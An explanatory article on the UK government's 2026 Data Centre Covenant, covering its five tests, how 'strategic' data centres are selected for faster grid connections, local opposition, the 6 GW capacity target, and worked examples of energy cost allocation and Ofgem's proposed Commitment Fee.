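# The UK Data Centre Covenant: its five tests and what meeting them earns

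## What the Covenant is and why the government wrote it

HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) is a policy paper that the UK government published with the Budget on 28 October 2026. It sets out a bargain. The government encourages all data centres in the UK to meet five tests, and those it judges "strategic" must meet them to get its help, above all a faster connection to the electricity grid. In brief, a data centre should:

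1. Pay the energy costs it creates, so that they do not land on households and other businesses.
2. Invest in the community around it, in proportion to its size.
3. Use energy and water efficiently, protect nature, and pass on waste heat where a neighbour can use it.
4. Create lasting jobs and apprenticeships, and favour British suppliers and technology.
5. Strengthen national security, partly by giving the NHS and other public services secure computing inside the UK.

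The tests are policy, not law, so a developer who wants nothing from the government can ignore all five. But a data centre needs a grid connection, and the UK is short of them.

### What a data centre is, and why its size is a number of megawatts

A data centre is a warehouse-like building full of the computers behind online banking, streaming, public services and nearly everything else people do digitally. Hewitt (2026), in *Data centres*, a briefing for the House of Commons Library, sorts them by use and ownership. Some organisations run an "enterprise" site only for their own use. Co-location operators rent space to customers. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google build huge "hyperscale" sites, and AI data centres are specialised for the heavy computing that AI needs. The categories overlap, and press reports use "hyperscale" for almost any very large project.

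AI data centres differ from ordinary ones mainly in their chips. Ordinary data centres rely on central processing units, which suit databases and websites, while AI data centres rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do far more calculations at once. The *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) compares a GPU with 5,120 cores to a high-end central processor with 28. Operators pack GPUs densely and run them continuously, which uses a lot of power and produces a lot of heat. Cooling can take up to 40% of a data centre's energy.

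Electricity therefore limits how much computing a building can do, and the industry states a site's capacity as the maximum power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). DSIT's rule of thumb is that 1 GW runs about a million high-end GPUs. That assumes 1,000 watts per chip and no power for other equipment, so real sites run fewer GPUs per gigawatt. One planned site in Essex was to start with 23,040 Nvidia chips in 50 MW, or more than 2,000 watts per chip.

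A megawatt figure can refer to either a data centre's rated IT load or its grid connection, though, and announcements do not always make clear which. The rated IT load is the maximum power that the computing equipment is designed to draw. The grid connection has to carry that load plus the cooling and everything else on the site. Suppose a developer plans 100 MW of computing equipment, and cooling and other overhead need another 30 MW. The developer must then ask for a 130 MW connection.

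### The wait for power

That request would join a long queue for new demand connections. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, estimates that data centres account for about 73 GW of the queue, across roughly 315 schemes. That is over one and a half times Great Britain's peak electricity demand in 2025, which was about 45 GW according to The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). The average scheme is around 230 MW, so the 130 MW project is smaller than average.

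Developers are unlikely to build all of this. Ofgem regards a material share of the schemes as speculative or unviable, and some of the rest are not for AI. The totals also vary with who is counting and when. *Location, location, location*, published in May 2026 by the industry body techUK, cites almost 100 GW from the head of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which plans the electricity system, and about 50 GW from a February Ofgem document. The count of 315 schemes dates from June, according to Journal du Net's *Microsoft se retire du projet de centre de données d'IA avec Nscale*. So 73 GW is a poor forecast of how much power the country will need to supply, though it is better evidence of how crowded the queue is for developers who do intend to build.

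Just before the Budget, ministers saw how a long wait for grid power could damage a data centre project. The British company Nscale was planning a £2 billion AI data centre at Loughton, Essex, with 50 MW of capacity at first and room to grow to 90 MW. It was due to open in early 2027 with Microsoft as the main tenant, and ministers had presented it as a major part of their plans for home-grown AI infrastructure. On 18 October 2026 the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out. UK Power Networks, which owns the local grid, had reportedly told Nscale that it could not supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s, as ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply* recounts.

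Microsoft has not publicly given power as its reason for leaving the deal. It declined to comment to Reuters, whose report Business Standard published as *Microsoft exits Nscale data centre deal in UK amid power delays* (2026), and told ITPro only that the decision concerned a single site. Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue", but said it remained committed to Loughton and was looking at other sources of power. The site was still a scaffolding yard in March, according to a Guardian report cited in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages*. A delay of five years or more would be hard for any customer to accept because AI chips become outdated so quickly, and the power requested for Loughton was less than the invented project needs.

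### Local opposition

The other obstacle is local opposition. Auchtertool, a village of 600 people in Fife, has become the best-known case. A Scottish developer, ILI Group, wants to build a £5 billion, 600 MW data centre on farmland at its edge. The site would be larger than the village, with buildings up to 35 metres high. The Irish Times' *‘People are frightened’* (2026) quotes Andrea Cail, who chairs the community council: "The scale is just overwhelming." LBC's *Fury over plans to build supersized AI data centre* reports that residents at a village meeting also raised concerns about noise, heat, house prices and lost holiday bookings. The plan has drawn more than 1,600 objections, over twice the village's population, so many must have come from elsewhere. ILI says its responsibility is to listen and respond constructively. New Scottish rules on environmental assessment have delayed the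 decision.

Opposition is larger still in North Wales, where the land is already industrial. The developer wants to build a data centre campus on and around the derelict Ferodo brake-lining factory near Caernarfon, beside the Menai Strait. It would need a 450 MW connection and cover about 41 hectares. A petition against it had more than 22,000 signatures shortly before a protest march on 10 October and passed 26,000 before the Budget. Spridgeon's *Protest planned over huge AI data centre at former factory site* lists objections including noise, pollution, wildlife, water use, electricity costs and the small number of permanent jobs. The developer replies that evidence about other data centres does not apply to this one, and that its cooling system would recirculate water instead of constantly drawing more. It promises 200 permanent jobs, according to TechRadar's *Controversial North Wales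 data center the size of ‘57 football pitches’*, whereas the factory once employed up to 1,500 people.

Most of these complaints correspond to one of the five tests: bills to test one, a lack of local benefit to test two, water and wildlife to test three, and jobs to test four. Noise and air pollution do not get a new test because the Treasury says existing rules already cover them. No test limits how big a data centre can be or how close to a village it can stand, which is the main complaint at Auchtertool, so a developer there could meet all five tests and still face most of the same objectors.

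Early signs suggest that the Covenant has not calmed opposition. On 30 November, a month after its publication, Scottish Greens' *17,300 object to world’s largest data centre in Dumfries and Galloway* (2026) reported 17,300 objections to a scheme at Chapelcross. That is far more than at Auchtertool, though the party is campaigning against the Chapelcross scheme and a month is not long.

### Where the 6 GW comes from

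The government accepts these difficulties because it wants developers to build far more data centres than the UK has. The Treasury estimates that the national interest requires "6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030", largely so that the country does not depend on computing overseas.

In July 2025, before the Covenant, DSIT under Keir Starmer's government published its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a plan for the country's computing power, along with an evidence annex. For the annex, DSIT had commissioned the consultancy McKinsey to model demand and supply. McKinsey estimated, among other things, how fast each industry would adopt AI, how often people would use chatbots and how much computing each use would take. In its central scenario, UK demand rises from 1.8 GW of IT load in 2024 to 6.3 GW in 2030. The low and high scenarios give 5.1 GW and 8.5 GW.

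DSIT described this work as preliminary and not an agreed government forecast. It does not appear to have updated the modelling since, as the April 2026 corrections to its *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) concern only environmental figures. AI changes quickly enough that estimates made fifteen months ago could be too high or too low. More efficient models would need less computing per task, but people might use them more.

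The second problem is calling this demand "AI", because McKinsey's 6.3 GW covers all computing. AI made up about a third of demand in 2024, which leaves about 1.2 GW of traditional computing. McKinsey projects that this will grow by 6% a year, so it would reach about 1.7 GW by 2030. The central scenario would therefore include roughly 4.6 GW of demand for AI, not 6 GW.

This probably explains why Hewitt, citing the annex, writes that the UK will need around 6 GW of "data centre capacity", without "AI", which matches McKinsey's total. The Treasury's wording is closer to what ministers said when the annex came out. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* records that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, forecast a need for at least 6 GW of "AI-capable" capacity, and one passage of the annex gives the same amount of "AI-ready" capacity as a goal for 2030. It looks as though a rounded total came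 to be used as an AI figure. An AI-only need of 6 GW is not absurd, since it is higher than in McKinsey's central scenario but lower than in its high one. McKinsey also left out any significant growth in training the most advanced models in the UK, which would add to demand.

The size of the task depends on whether the 6 GW refers to all data centre capacity or only to AI capacity. The UK has an estimated 2 GW of data centre capacity today, excluding enterprise sites, so reaching 6 GW in total would mean tripling it. McKinsey put AI capacity at only about 0.5 GW in 2025, so reaching 6 GW of AI capacity would mean a twelvefold increase in five years.

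Neither reading looks easy to reach. According to the annex, supply could be only 3.3 GW in 2030, although the yearly figures in its medium supply scenario add up to 5.3 GW. Computer Weekly expected 4.9 GW, based on the planning status of known projects. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee, NESO forecast 5.2 GW, with a range of 3.7 to 6.3 GW. These estimates cover all data centres, so even the top of NESO's range would leave less than 6 GW for AI after ordinary computing is subtracted.

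An IT load of 6 GW equals sixty data centres the size of the invented project. With the same overhead, they would need 7.8 GW of grid connections in total.

### From AI Growth Zones to the Covenant

Before the Covenant, the government's main tool for getting large sites built was the AI Growth Zone, an area designated for large AI data centres. There are five zones, and each is meant to be able to support more than 500 MW. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the package the government announced for them in November 2025 includes priority for grid connections, a national team of planning experts to assist councils, and cheaper electricity in regions where wind farms generate more than the grid can carry. For a 500 MW data centre, the discount is £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. Running at full capacity for a year, a data centre of that size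 in Scotland would save about £105 million.

Councils gain too, because they keep all the extra business rates that new developments in a zone generate. But several sites in the zones have met widespread opposition from residents who see too little benefit for themselves, according to TechRadar's *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*. A Growth Zone also helps only the projects inside it. The Covenant instead ties help to a developer's commitments, which in principle lets the government support a good project anywhere and gives it something to offer nearby residents.

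Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, raised the idea earlier in October in an interview with the Financial Times. He said the government would not let new AI infrastructure benefit only "foreign firms and foreign billionaires". TechRadar reported that ministers were then considering criteria that developers would have to meet before they could build at all. Local investment could include payments to residents, and developers might get fast-tracked planning approval as well as priority for power.

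The version that Chancellor John Healey announced on 28 October, in the Burnham government's first Budget, was milder. Operators must meet the tests to get government help, but not to get permission to build. The Treasury's examples of local spending are transport, parks and town centres, not payments to residents. Some early coverage did not reflect the change. CNA carried a report that the Covenant would be "requiring operators" to invest locally, create jobs and protect water supplies, but this is true only of operators that want the help.

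It is uncertain how much the tests will change what developers do. Walter Kulvik, a partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, told ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant* that major developers already budget for local jobs and infrastructure, and that the proposal may make little difference to the bigger sites. If he is right, the tests will cost those developers little and they will be interested mainly in the offer of power, while smaller firms would have more to change.

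The government published two other documents on the same day as the Covenant, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) discusses all three together. The first is the government's response to its consultation on faster grid connections for strategic demand (the Connections Response), which covers how a favoured project could get power sooner. The second is a draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres (the draft NPS), which would guide ministers' decisions on planning applications for the largest projects in England. The draft NPS is open for consultation until 8 January 2027.

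## Which data centres must meet the tests, and who decides

A data centre can open, connect to the grid and operate without meeting any of the five tests, although news reports have described them as a requirement. The tests are policy, so they do not on their own allow a regulator to fine an operator or a resident to sue one.

HM Treasury distinguishes three levels:

| Which data centres | What the government asks of them | What they can get |
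|---|---|---|
| All | It encourages them to meet the tests | No extra help |
| Strategic | They must meet the tests, plus criteria it has yet to publish | Consideration for a faster grid connection |
| Exceptionally strategic | At least the same | Possible approval for temporary generation on site as well |

A developer who passes all five tests has met only one condition for help. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government will define "strategic" later, together with "additional criteria such projects will be expected to meet".

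The tests themselves use these levels less consistently. The Treasury asks only strategic data centres for a Local Benefit Plan, but it wants every new facility to be efficient. It first asks all data centres to publish annual energy and water reports, then a few lines later asks this only of strategic ones and says it will "strongly encourage" existing operators to follow. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026) adds a fourth label in its summary of test four, which says the "most strategically important" data centres should contribute to British AI hardware. It is unclear whether these are the same as the "exceptionally strategic" ones.

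### What "strategic" means so far

The government has promised a Strategic Framework Document that will give the scope, criteria and process for choosing projects. It has said only that this will come "in due course". On 21 November, more than three weeks after the Budget, The Legal 500 still listed the definition of "strategic" among the details the government had not settled.

In February, before the Budget, techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* called for a definition that reflects the different types of data centre. The day after the Budget, techUK's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) welcomed the Covenant but said important details were still missing.

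The best clues are in a consultation paper that the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) published in March, *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026). DESNZ planned to publish a list of strategic projects and to include the AI Growth Zones, so a developer inside a zone probably has the best claim. One of the paper's worked examples is a 200 MW AI data centre, but DESNZ set no minimum size and described the choice of projects as "business size agnostic". On that basis, the invented project, with 100 MW of computing equipment, is not too small to qualify.

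A data centre would face plenty of competition for an earlier connection, including from other kinds of project. In the DESNZ paper, "strategic demand" covers any large electricity user that the government wants connected sooner, and the examples include a port, a green steel plant and charging hubs for electric vehicles.

### How a project gets selected

The government has confirmed that selection will run through the Connections Accelerator Service, a DESNZ-led scheme for important projects stuck in the connections queue. The service grew out of an informal "triage service" that, by DESNZ's account, secured or safeguarded more than £35 billion of investment. Its pilot began in December 2025 and has helped prisons and hospitals as well as data centres and manufacturers. Until now the service has mostly helped developers look for workarounds within the existing rules, such as a connection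 the network can cut back at busy times. Under the new arrangements it will also be the route to priority treatment.

DESNZ described the selection process in March. The Strategic Framework Document may change it, but it is the only version available.

To enter a project, a developer needs a sponsor, which must be a government department, a devolved government or a mayoral strategic authority (a regional body in England led by an elected mayor). An ordinary council cannot be a sponsor. The sponsor submits the project on a set template and must check that the project is credible and the data accurate. If the invented project were in West Yorkshire, its developer could approach the combined authority there or a government department. In an English county without a mayoral authority, it could approach only a government department. In Scotland the devolved government could sponsor a project,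 but this may be awkward for large ones because the Scottish Parliament backed a de facto moratorium on hyperscale data centres in September, according to TechRadar.

Officials then score the project from 1 to 4 on each relevant criterion and add up the scores. They judge most projects on either economic or social grounds, and a project that fits both gets a "holistic" score. The economic criteria are capital investment, long-term jobs, and how well the project's sector fits the government's Industrial Strategy. The social criteria are whether the project serves one of the government's missions other than growth, and how much difference it would make. Officials can add a "boost" for national security or for exceptional circumstances such as public interest.

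On the economic criteria, a project can score between 3 and 12. The invented project would cost roughly £1 billion at the £9.5 million per megawatt that Ofgem assumes, so it might get a 4 for investment. AI probably fits the Industrial Strategy well enough for another 4. The Caernarfon developer promises 200 permanent jobs for a 450 MW connection. At that rate, a 130 MW connection would bring about 58 jobs, which might earn a 1 and bring the total to 9. These scores are guesses, since DESNZ has not published the figures that earn each score or the minimum total a project needs. Because officials add the scores together, a very expensive data centre with few staff can still do well.

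**Regional shortlisting.** Officials sort the projects that meet the minimum into regional lists that match the network companies' areas, then consult those companies on what is feasible. Only a small number can go forward because the companies have limited staff and resources. A good score might therefore not be enough where the local network is full, as it reportedly was at Loughton.

The scoring has no criterion for a project's effect on energy bills, water use, waste heat or investment in the host community. The jobs criterion overlaps with test four and the security boost with test five, but a project could come top of the list and still fail the first three tests, so somebody has to check those separately.

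### Ministers make the final choice

The Ministerial Control Centre may make this decision. The Minister for AI, currently Kanishka Narayan, chairs this new group. The Legal 500 reports that Treasury and energy ministers will support him. It mentions no environment or local government minister, even though two of the tests concern the environment and local communities.

The group will "consider" support for strategic projects. It is unclear how it will divide the work with the Connections Accelerator Service. Perhaps officials will score and shortlist projects and ministers will decide the final list, but Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner says the responsibilities of government, regulators, planning authorities, NESO and the network companies still need clarifying.

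Central government decides what is strategic and NESO only carries out the decision, as Whiter stresses in *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*, a guide to the DESNZ proposals from the law firm Burges Salmon. Under the March plan, the government would name its chosen projects in a published plan and give that plan legal standing through a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation. The energy secretary would then direct NESO to prioritise those projects. Each direction would have to identify the project and explain why it falls within the plan.

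NESO must follow a stricter process when it picks a priority project itself. It has to consult the public for at least 28 days and publish its reasons, and Ofgem can reject the choice. DESNZ's draft rules remove all of these steps when NESO follows a ministerial direction. If the final rules keep that wording, ministers, who want 6 GW by 2030, will choose the projects without a public consultation on each one or an Ofgem veto. Residents would have to rely on the explanation in the direction and on Parliament.

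The government intends to have the criteria and process in place for NESO's second "Gate 2" application window, due in mid-2027. At Gate 2, a project shows that it is ready, for example by having secured its land, and receives a confirmed place in the queue.

### What is still missing

A developer who wanted to prove today that a project meets the tests would run into four gaps:

- **A pass mark for each test.** Test three has a figure for energy efficiency, but most of the wording is closer to "fair share", "substantial investment" and "wherever practical". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer assumes that paying Ofgem's proposed Commitment Fee is part of test one, and asks how else the government expects developers to satisfy it.
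- **A way to combine the results.** Strategic data centres "must meet" the tests, which suggests that failing one is fatal. The government has not said whether a generous Local Benefit Plan could make up for, say, a weak record on British suppliers.
- **Someone to check.** Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out that the policy paper does not name an assessor or say when developers must submit their evidence.
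- **A rule for taking help away.** The government has not explained what happens to a developer that gets its connection and then breaks its promises.

The closest thing to a withdrawal rule is in DESNZ's draft changes to NESO's procedures. If a project that NESO has prioritised changes its technology, location or connection date, NESO can reconsider its status. A project that loses priority normally has to reapply at the next window. For projects chosen by ministers, the draft adds only that NESO will "work with the UK Government" if the technology changes. The draft does not cover a developer that hires fewer apprentices than it promised or stops paying for the park.

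The lack of a rule is a bigger problem because the developer gets its reward early, when it moves up the queue, while many of its promises run for the life of the building. Once the site has power, the government has much less to withhold. The Commitment Fee would not solve this, since Ofgem proposes to hold the money only until the connection goes live. To keep its influence over the developer, the government would need something that lasts longer, such as a contract with penalties or a condition attached to the connection.

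The tests can also change. The Treasury says it will keep them under review so that commitments "remain proportionate". It has not said whether a project chosen under one version would have to meet a later one.

### What developers and residents can do now

A developer first needs to find a sponsor. Whiter advises approaching one early, because waiting for the formal process to open may be too late, and suggests preparing the case around the economic and social criteria. Starting with incomplete figures does little harm, as the service accepts projects at any time and rescores them when the sponsor sends new information. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner adds that developers who hope for strategic status will need to plan and budget for the commitments. Since nobody knows what evidence the assessor will want, it makes sense to give each commitment a number and a date, such as "forty apprenticeships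 by 2031", which will be easier to prove than "support for local skills".

A resident or councillor cannot yet ask for a certificate of compliance, because none exists. They can ask:

- whether the project has a sponsor, and which body it is;
- what investment and job figures the sponsor submitted, and how it checked them;
- what evidence the developer has for each of the five tests, and who could enforce each promise;
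- once ministers have chosen a project, what reasons they gave NESO.

Sponsors are public bodies, so residents can make a freedom of information request if an informal one fails, although a sponsor may withhold commercially sensitive figures. Sponsors are also worth lobbying before they nominate a project, because the developer still needs the nomination. Nothing in the March process prevents a mayor from refusing to nominate one until the developer has put its local commitments in writing.

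### Whether the tests have any force

Kat Jones, of the countryside charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland, argues that the Covenant is toothless, and the gaps above give her a good case. ITPro likewise judged much of it "aspirational". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions a "cynical view" that the government wrote the Covenant to politically balance the more developer-friendly Connections Response, published the same day.

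Walter Kulvik's doubt, described earlier, is different. He thinks the biggest developers already pay for local jobs and infrastructure, in which case even a strictly enforced Covenant would change little at their sites. This is plausible for local spending but less convincing for the tests as a whole, because a developer that already funds its local community would not necessarily buy British chips or find a use for its waste heat.

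The reply to both is that the government controls access to grid connections, which developers badly need. The Legal 500 explains that a deliverable connection affects what a site is worth, whether banks will lend against it and how easily the owner can sell it. A developer facing a connection date in the mid-2030s might accept expensive conditions to get power in 2029. A fine could be a weaker incentive than an earlier connection.

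But this works only on developers who need the help and have a chance of getting it. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects a two-tier market, in which smaller projects, those in less crowded parts of the grid and those with their own source of power may manage without strategic status. A rough calculation suggests that most projects will not have that status. Meeting the 6 GW target would need 7.8 GW of connections, which is equivalent to 34 of the roughly 315 schemes in the queue at their average size. Even if ministers chose enough projects to meet the whole target, around nine in ten schemes in the queue would get no priority, and the tests would remain voluntary for them. Many of those schemes will never be built, but those that are could still affect people living nearby.

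The government's 6 GW target also weakens its bargaining position, because it will miss the target if it rejects too many projects for failing the tests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that heavy conditions could deter the investment the policy is meant to attract.

DC Byte (2026), a data centre research firm, is more hopeful. It accepts that local investment, environmental standards and job creation will raise the cost of building, but thinks that less opposition and clearer dates for getting power could save developers from delays and cancellations. It classes 73% of UK data centre capacity as being at an early stage of development. If that is right, many developers can still change their designs and budgets to suit the tests. But DC Byte's support depends on the government giving the recommendations substance and making them clear to developers, which it has not yet done.

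### How Australia moved towards binding rules

Australia also began with voluntary standards. Its federal government issued expectations for data centres and AI infrastructure developers in March 2026 and has since announced legislation. The government has made concessions on the way to that legislation. Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026) reports that Queensland and the Northern Territory claimed victory in August after a dispute with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese over renewable energy for data centres. In September the government opened a consultation on AI training and large data centres with *Getting it right* (2026), a paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

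The state of Victoria, which has more than 50 data centres, has gone further. Its Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan, also from September, enforces the federal expectations through planning law. National Law Review's *Victoria* describes a new legal category for data centres, with new controls on which authorities must be notified or consulted. Victoria expects developers to build away from homes, schools and childcare centres, and intends to ban new data centres from its "green wedge" zones. The Covenant has no equivalent test. Victoria also promises not to change its requirements unpredictably for projects already under way.

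The Victorian plan is only a few months old, so it is too early to know whether it will produce better data centres or just fewer. Its main advantage over the Covenant is that it covers developers who want no special treatment, because they all need a site. The UK government could cover some of these developers through the draft NPS, which would make several of the tests count in planning decisions on the largest projects in England.

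## Test one: paying for energy costs and grid capacity

Under test one, HM Treasury wants data centres to cover "any energy costs they create" and to make "credible commitments" for the grid capacity they request. The second part is much easier to check. Ofgem has proposed a Commitment Fee that would make it expensive to reserve capacity without using it, but the government has not published a method for working out what one data centre costs everybody else.

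The test also includes the more hopeful claim that data centres should reduce the share of energy system costs that households and businesses pay. In its explanation, the Treasury says only that new demand "may" help, and it gives no figures for the effect on bills.

### Which costs a large user creates, and who pays them

| Cost | How a data centre can add to it | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|
| Connection works | The site needs its own cables and transformers, and often a substation | Mostly the data centre |
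| Wider reinforcement | The shared network may need new lines or larger equipment, sometimes far from the site | All users, including the data centre, through network charges |
| Wholesale electricity | Extra demand brings more expensive power stations into use | The data centre pays for its own electricity, but a higher price affects everyone |
| Payments to generators to switch off | A site in the wrong place can make congestion on the grid worse | All users, through their bills |

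Connection works are the simplest to deal with, because the network company can identify who the equipment is for. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), the consultation paper that proposes the Commitment Fee, explains that large users must generally guarantee the full cost of their connection when they accept an offer or soon afterwards. Some developers want to build this equipment themselves. Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026) set out plans for a new type of licence that would let more of them build and own high-voltage equipment, provided this does not raise costs for other consumers.

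The cost of grid reinforcement is harder to assign to a single project. Suppose the invented project's 130 MW connection needs a new substation and also overloads a line thirty miles away. The developer pays for the substation. The network company upgrades the line and recovers the money over decades from everyone who uses the grid. The data centre also pays network charges, which vary by location but do not match the cost of the works that one site triggers. If the site closes after ten years, other customers keep paying for the line.

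Ofgem expects such cases to become more common as individual projects get bigger. It says it wants a "fair allocation" of the cost between large new users and other consumers but has not yet said what split would be fair.

The effect on wholesale prices is the least visible of the four. In most half-hours, the most expensive power station needed to meet demand sets the price for the whole market. One 130 MW site would barely move that price, but sixty of them might. If they did, everyone else would pay slightly more per unit, even though each operator paid its own electricity bill in full. New power stations could bring the price down again. This is presumably why the Treasury also asks data centres to support investment in clean power, though it does not say how much.

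### When a data centre lowers other people's bills

The Treasury's claim depends on many of the energy system's costs being fixed. Pylons and substations cost about the same to own however much electricity customers use, so if a new customer shares the cost, everyone else can pay less.

**A new data centre lowers the average charge only if the cost it adds per megawatt-hour (MWh) is below the existing average.** Let *C* be the system's yearly cost and *Q* the electricity that customers use, so the average charge is *C/Q*. If a data centre uses an extra *q* and adds a cost *c*, the new average is (*C* + *c*) / (*Q* + *q*), which is lower than *C/Q* only if *c/q* is less than *C/Q*.

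In an invented region, the network costs £500 million a year and customers use 10 million MWh a year, so the average charge is £50 per MWh. A new data centre uses 1 million MWh a year, a little less than the invented project would use if it drew its full 130 MW all year. The break-even point is £50 million a year in added network costs, which would leave the average charge unchanged.

| | Bills fall | Bills rise |
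|---|---|---|
| Cost the data centre adds each year | £20m | £80m |
| New total cost | £520m | £580m |
| New average charge per MWh | £47.27 | £52.73 |
| Effect on a household using 3 MWh a year | Saves about £8 | Pays about £8 more |
| What the data centre pays at the average charge | £47.3m | £52.7m |

In the expensive case, the data centre pays the same rate as everyone else, but it adds £80 million of costs and pays only £52.7 million. Other customers pay the remaining £27.3 million. The Treasury uses both "fair share" and "covering any energy costs they create" in the same sentence. Paying the same rate as everyone else could count as a fair share, but a developer would have to pay the full £80 million to meet the second, stricter wording.

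Even in the cheap case, if the data centre paid only the £20 million it added, everyone else would still pay £50 per MWh, so their bills would not fall. To lower other people's bills, a data centre has to pay more than the costs it creates. An operator could therefore meet the first half of the Treasury's sentence on costs without making the claim about lower bills true.

These calculations also leave out the wholesale price of electricity. In the cheap case, a rise of £2.73 per MWh would cancel the whole saving for other customers.

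Location largely determines whether a real project is closer to the cheap case or the expensive one. A site beside a closed factory or power station might be able to use spare equipment that customers are already paying for. A site on a full local network, as Loughton's reportedly is, would need a lot of new equipment.

It also depends on when the site uses power, because network companies build for the busiest hours. If the invented project could cut its demand from 130 MW to 90 MW for a few hours on cold winter evenings, the local network might not need to carry the last 40 MW at its busiest times. Macwhinnie, in *Working together to deliver faster, smarter grid connections*, a blog post for Ofgem, argues that this flexibility could reduce costs and help data centres connect sooner. But it is not clear how much they can offer, since an operator with a million pounds' worth of chips has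 a strong reason to keep them busy. Ofgem is setting up a taskforce to find out what is technically possible.

A national estimate of the effect on bills would have to add up many such cases, so it would depend on where developers build the planned 6 GW. The government is still working on a strategic plan for data centres. Until it publishes one, anyone who confidently claims that data centres will raise or lower bills nationally is guessing where they will be built.

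### Scotland and the AI Growth Zone discounts

The case for building in Scotland comes from the payments to generators. On windy days, Scottish wind farms can produce more electricity than the power lines to England can carry. NESO then pays some of them to switch off and pays other power stations, usually gas-fired ones further south, to make up the difference. Customers pay for both. The UK government's *Electricity network infrastructure* (2026) warns that these "constraint costs" could reach around £7 billion in 2030/31 without further action.

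A data centre in Scotland could use some of the wind power that would otherwise go to waste, but one in south-east England could not, because that power could not get through the grid bottleneck between them.

This argument has limits. A data centre runs all day and all year, so it needs power from elsewhere when the wind drops. Scotland also has grid bottlenecks, so a site in the wrong part of the country might need expensive reinforcement and do little to help. The savings for customers should also shrink as the government expands the grid to reduce constraint costs, and might be much smaller in 2039 than in 2029.

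AI Growth Zone discounts are worth £24 per MWh to a large data centre in a Scottish zone. If building there saves the electricity system at least that much, the saving covers the discount and nobody else loses. If it saves less, other customers or taxpayers have to fund the difference.

Whether the savings cover the discount depends on how often the lines are full. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that it costs £80 to switch off 1 MWh of wind power and replace it with gas. A data centre that runs constantly would avoid that cost only when the lines are full. If they are full for 30% of the year, the average saving is £24 per MWh, exactly enough to pay for a £24 discount. If new lines halve those hours to 15%, the saving falls to £12, and a fixed £24 discount for a 500 MW site running at full capacity would cost other people about £53 million a year.

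The discount also has to change where developers build. If a company would have chosen Scotland anyway, for cheap land or a cool climate, customers would have got the saving without funding a discount. Whoever checks test one should therefore count any discount against what the data centre pays. Otherwise an operator could claim to cover its costs while someone else pays part of its electricity bill.

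### Ofgem's proposed Commitment Fee

The Commitment Fee deals with developers who reserve grid capacity they may never use. Ofgem says that a grid connection and planning permission can greatly increase the value of land. Some firms therefore collect connection offers for several sites, hoping to sell one or two of them. A place in the queue lets them build but does not oblige them to. Network companies then have to plan for projects that will not be built, and real projects wait longer.

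The fee works more like a deposit. The developer provides security, which can be cash, a letter of credit from a bank or a performance bond, and gets all of it back if it builds as planned. It loses the security only if the project drops out or breaks the rules.

The formula multiplies the connection capacity in megawatts by an average building cost of £9.5 million per MW, then by a percentage that Ofgem has yet to choose. Ofgem proposes between 2.5% and 7.5%, which gives **£237,500 to £712,500 per MW**.

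For the invented project, the capacity that counts is the 130 MW connection, not the 100 MW of computing equipment:

- At the low end, 130 × £237,500 = about **£30.9 million**.
- At the high end, 130 × £712,500 = about **£92.6 million**.

The 30 MW for cooling and other overhead accounts for £7.1 million to £21.4 million of this. A developer who designs a more efficient building, or stops requesting capacity they may not need, would have to put up less money.

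The fee would apply to data centres that request 40 MW or more and connect to the high-voltage transmission network. It would also cover those that connect to a local network but need NESO to assess their effect on the transmission system. According to Ofgem, projects above 40 MW make up 99% of the data centre capacity in the queue.

The developer of a new project would provide the full security when accepting its connection offer and keep it in place until the connection goes live. Developers with projects already in the queue would have three months after the fee takes effect to provide it if they have signed an offer under the reformed connections process, or two months if their offer is unsigned. Projects due to go live within six months of the start date would be exempt.

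**When the developer loses it.** The table applies the proposed rules to the invented project.

| What the developer does after accepting the offer | Loss at the low end | Loss at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Builds and connects as planned | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cuts the request from 130 MW to 110 MW | £4.75m | £14.25m |
| Gives up, or loses its place for missing a milestone | £30.9m | £92.6m |
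| Switches the whole project to another use, such as a battery | £30.9m | £92.6m |

A developer could withdraw without owing the fee before accepting an offer or before the fee takes effect. If Ofgem later raised the fee, developers unwilling to provide the extra amount would have three months to withdraw without forfeiting the fee. Forfeited fees would go towards reducing transmission charges, partly compensating consumers for failed projects.

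#### What it would cost a serious developer

A developer who gets the money back still loses the use of it in the meantime. Ofgem found that data centre investors expect an average return of 10.95% a year. At that rate, a cash deposit for the hypothetical project would cost about £3.4 million to £10.1 million a year, ignoring any interest it earned. A letter of credit would probably be cheaper.

Ofgem tested the fee's effect on a hypothetical 100 MW data centre that would return 14.7% a year without it. If the site connected in 2029, its return would fall to 14.5% with a 2.5% fee or 14.2% with a 7.5% fee. If it had to wait until 2035, the same fees would reduce its return to 14.0% or 13.0%. Ofgem concludes that its fee range would not materially affect viable projects.

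That seems reasonable for a 2029 connection but less so for 2035, when the higher fee would cut the project's estimated value today by about a third, from £127 million to £84 million. The fee costs developers more the longer they wait, even when the grid causes the delay. Ofgem replies that speculative projects will leave the queue, which will shorten the wait. The fee also makes priority in the queue more valuable, because a strategic project that connects early gets its money back early.

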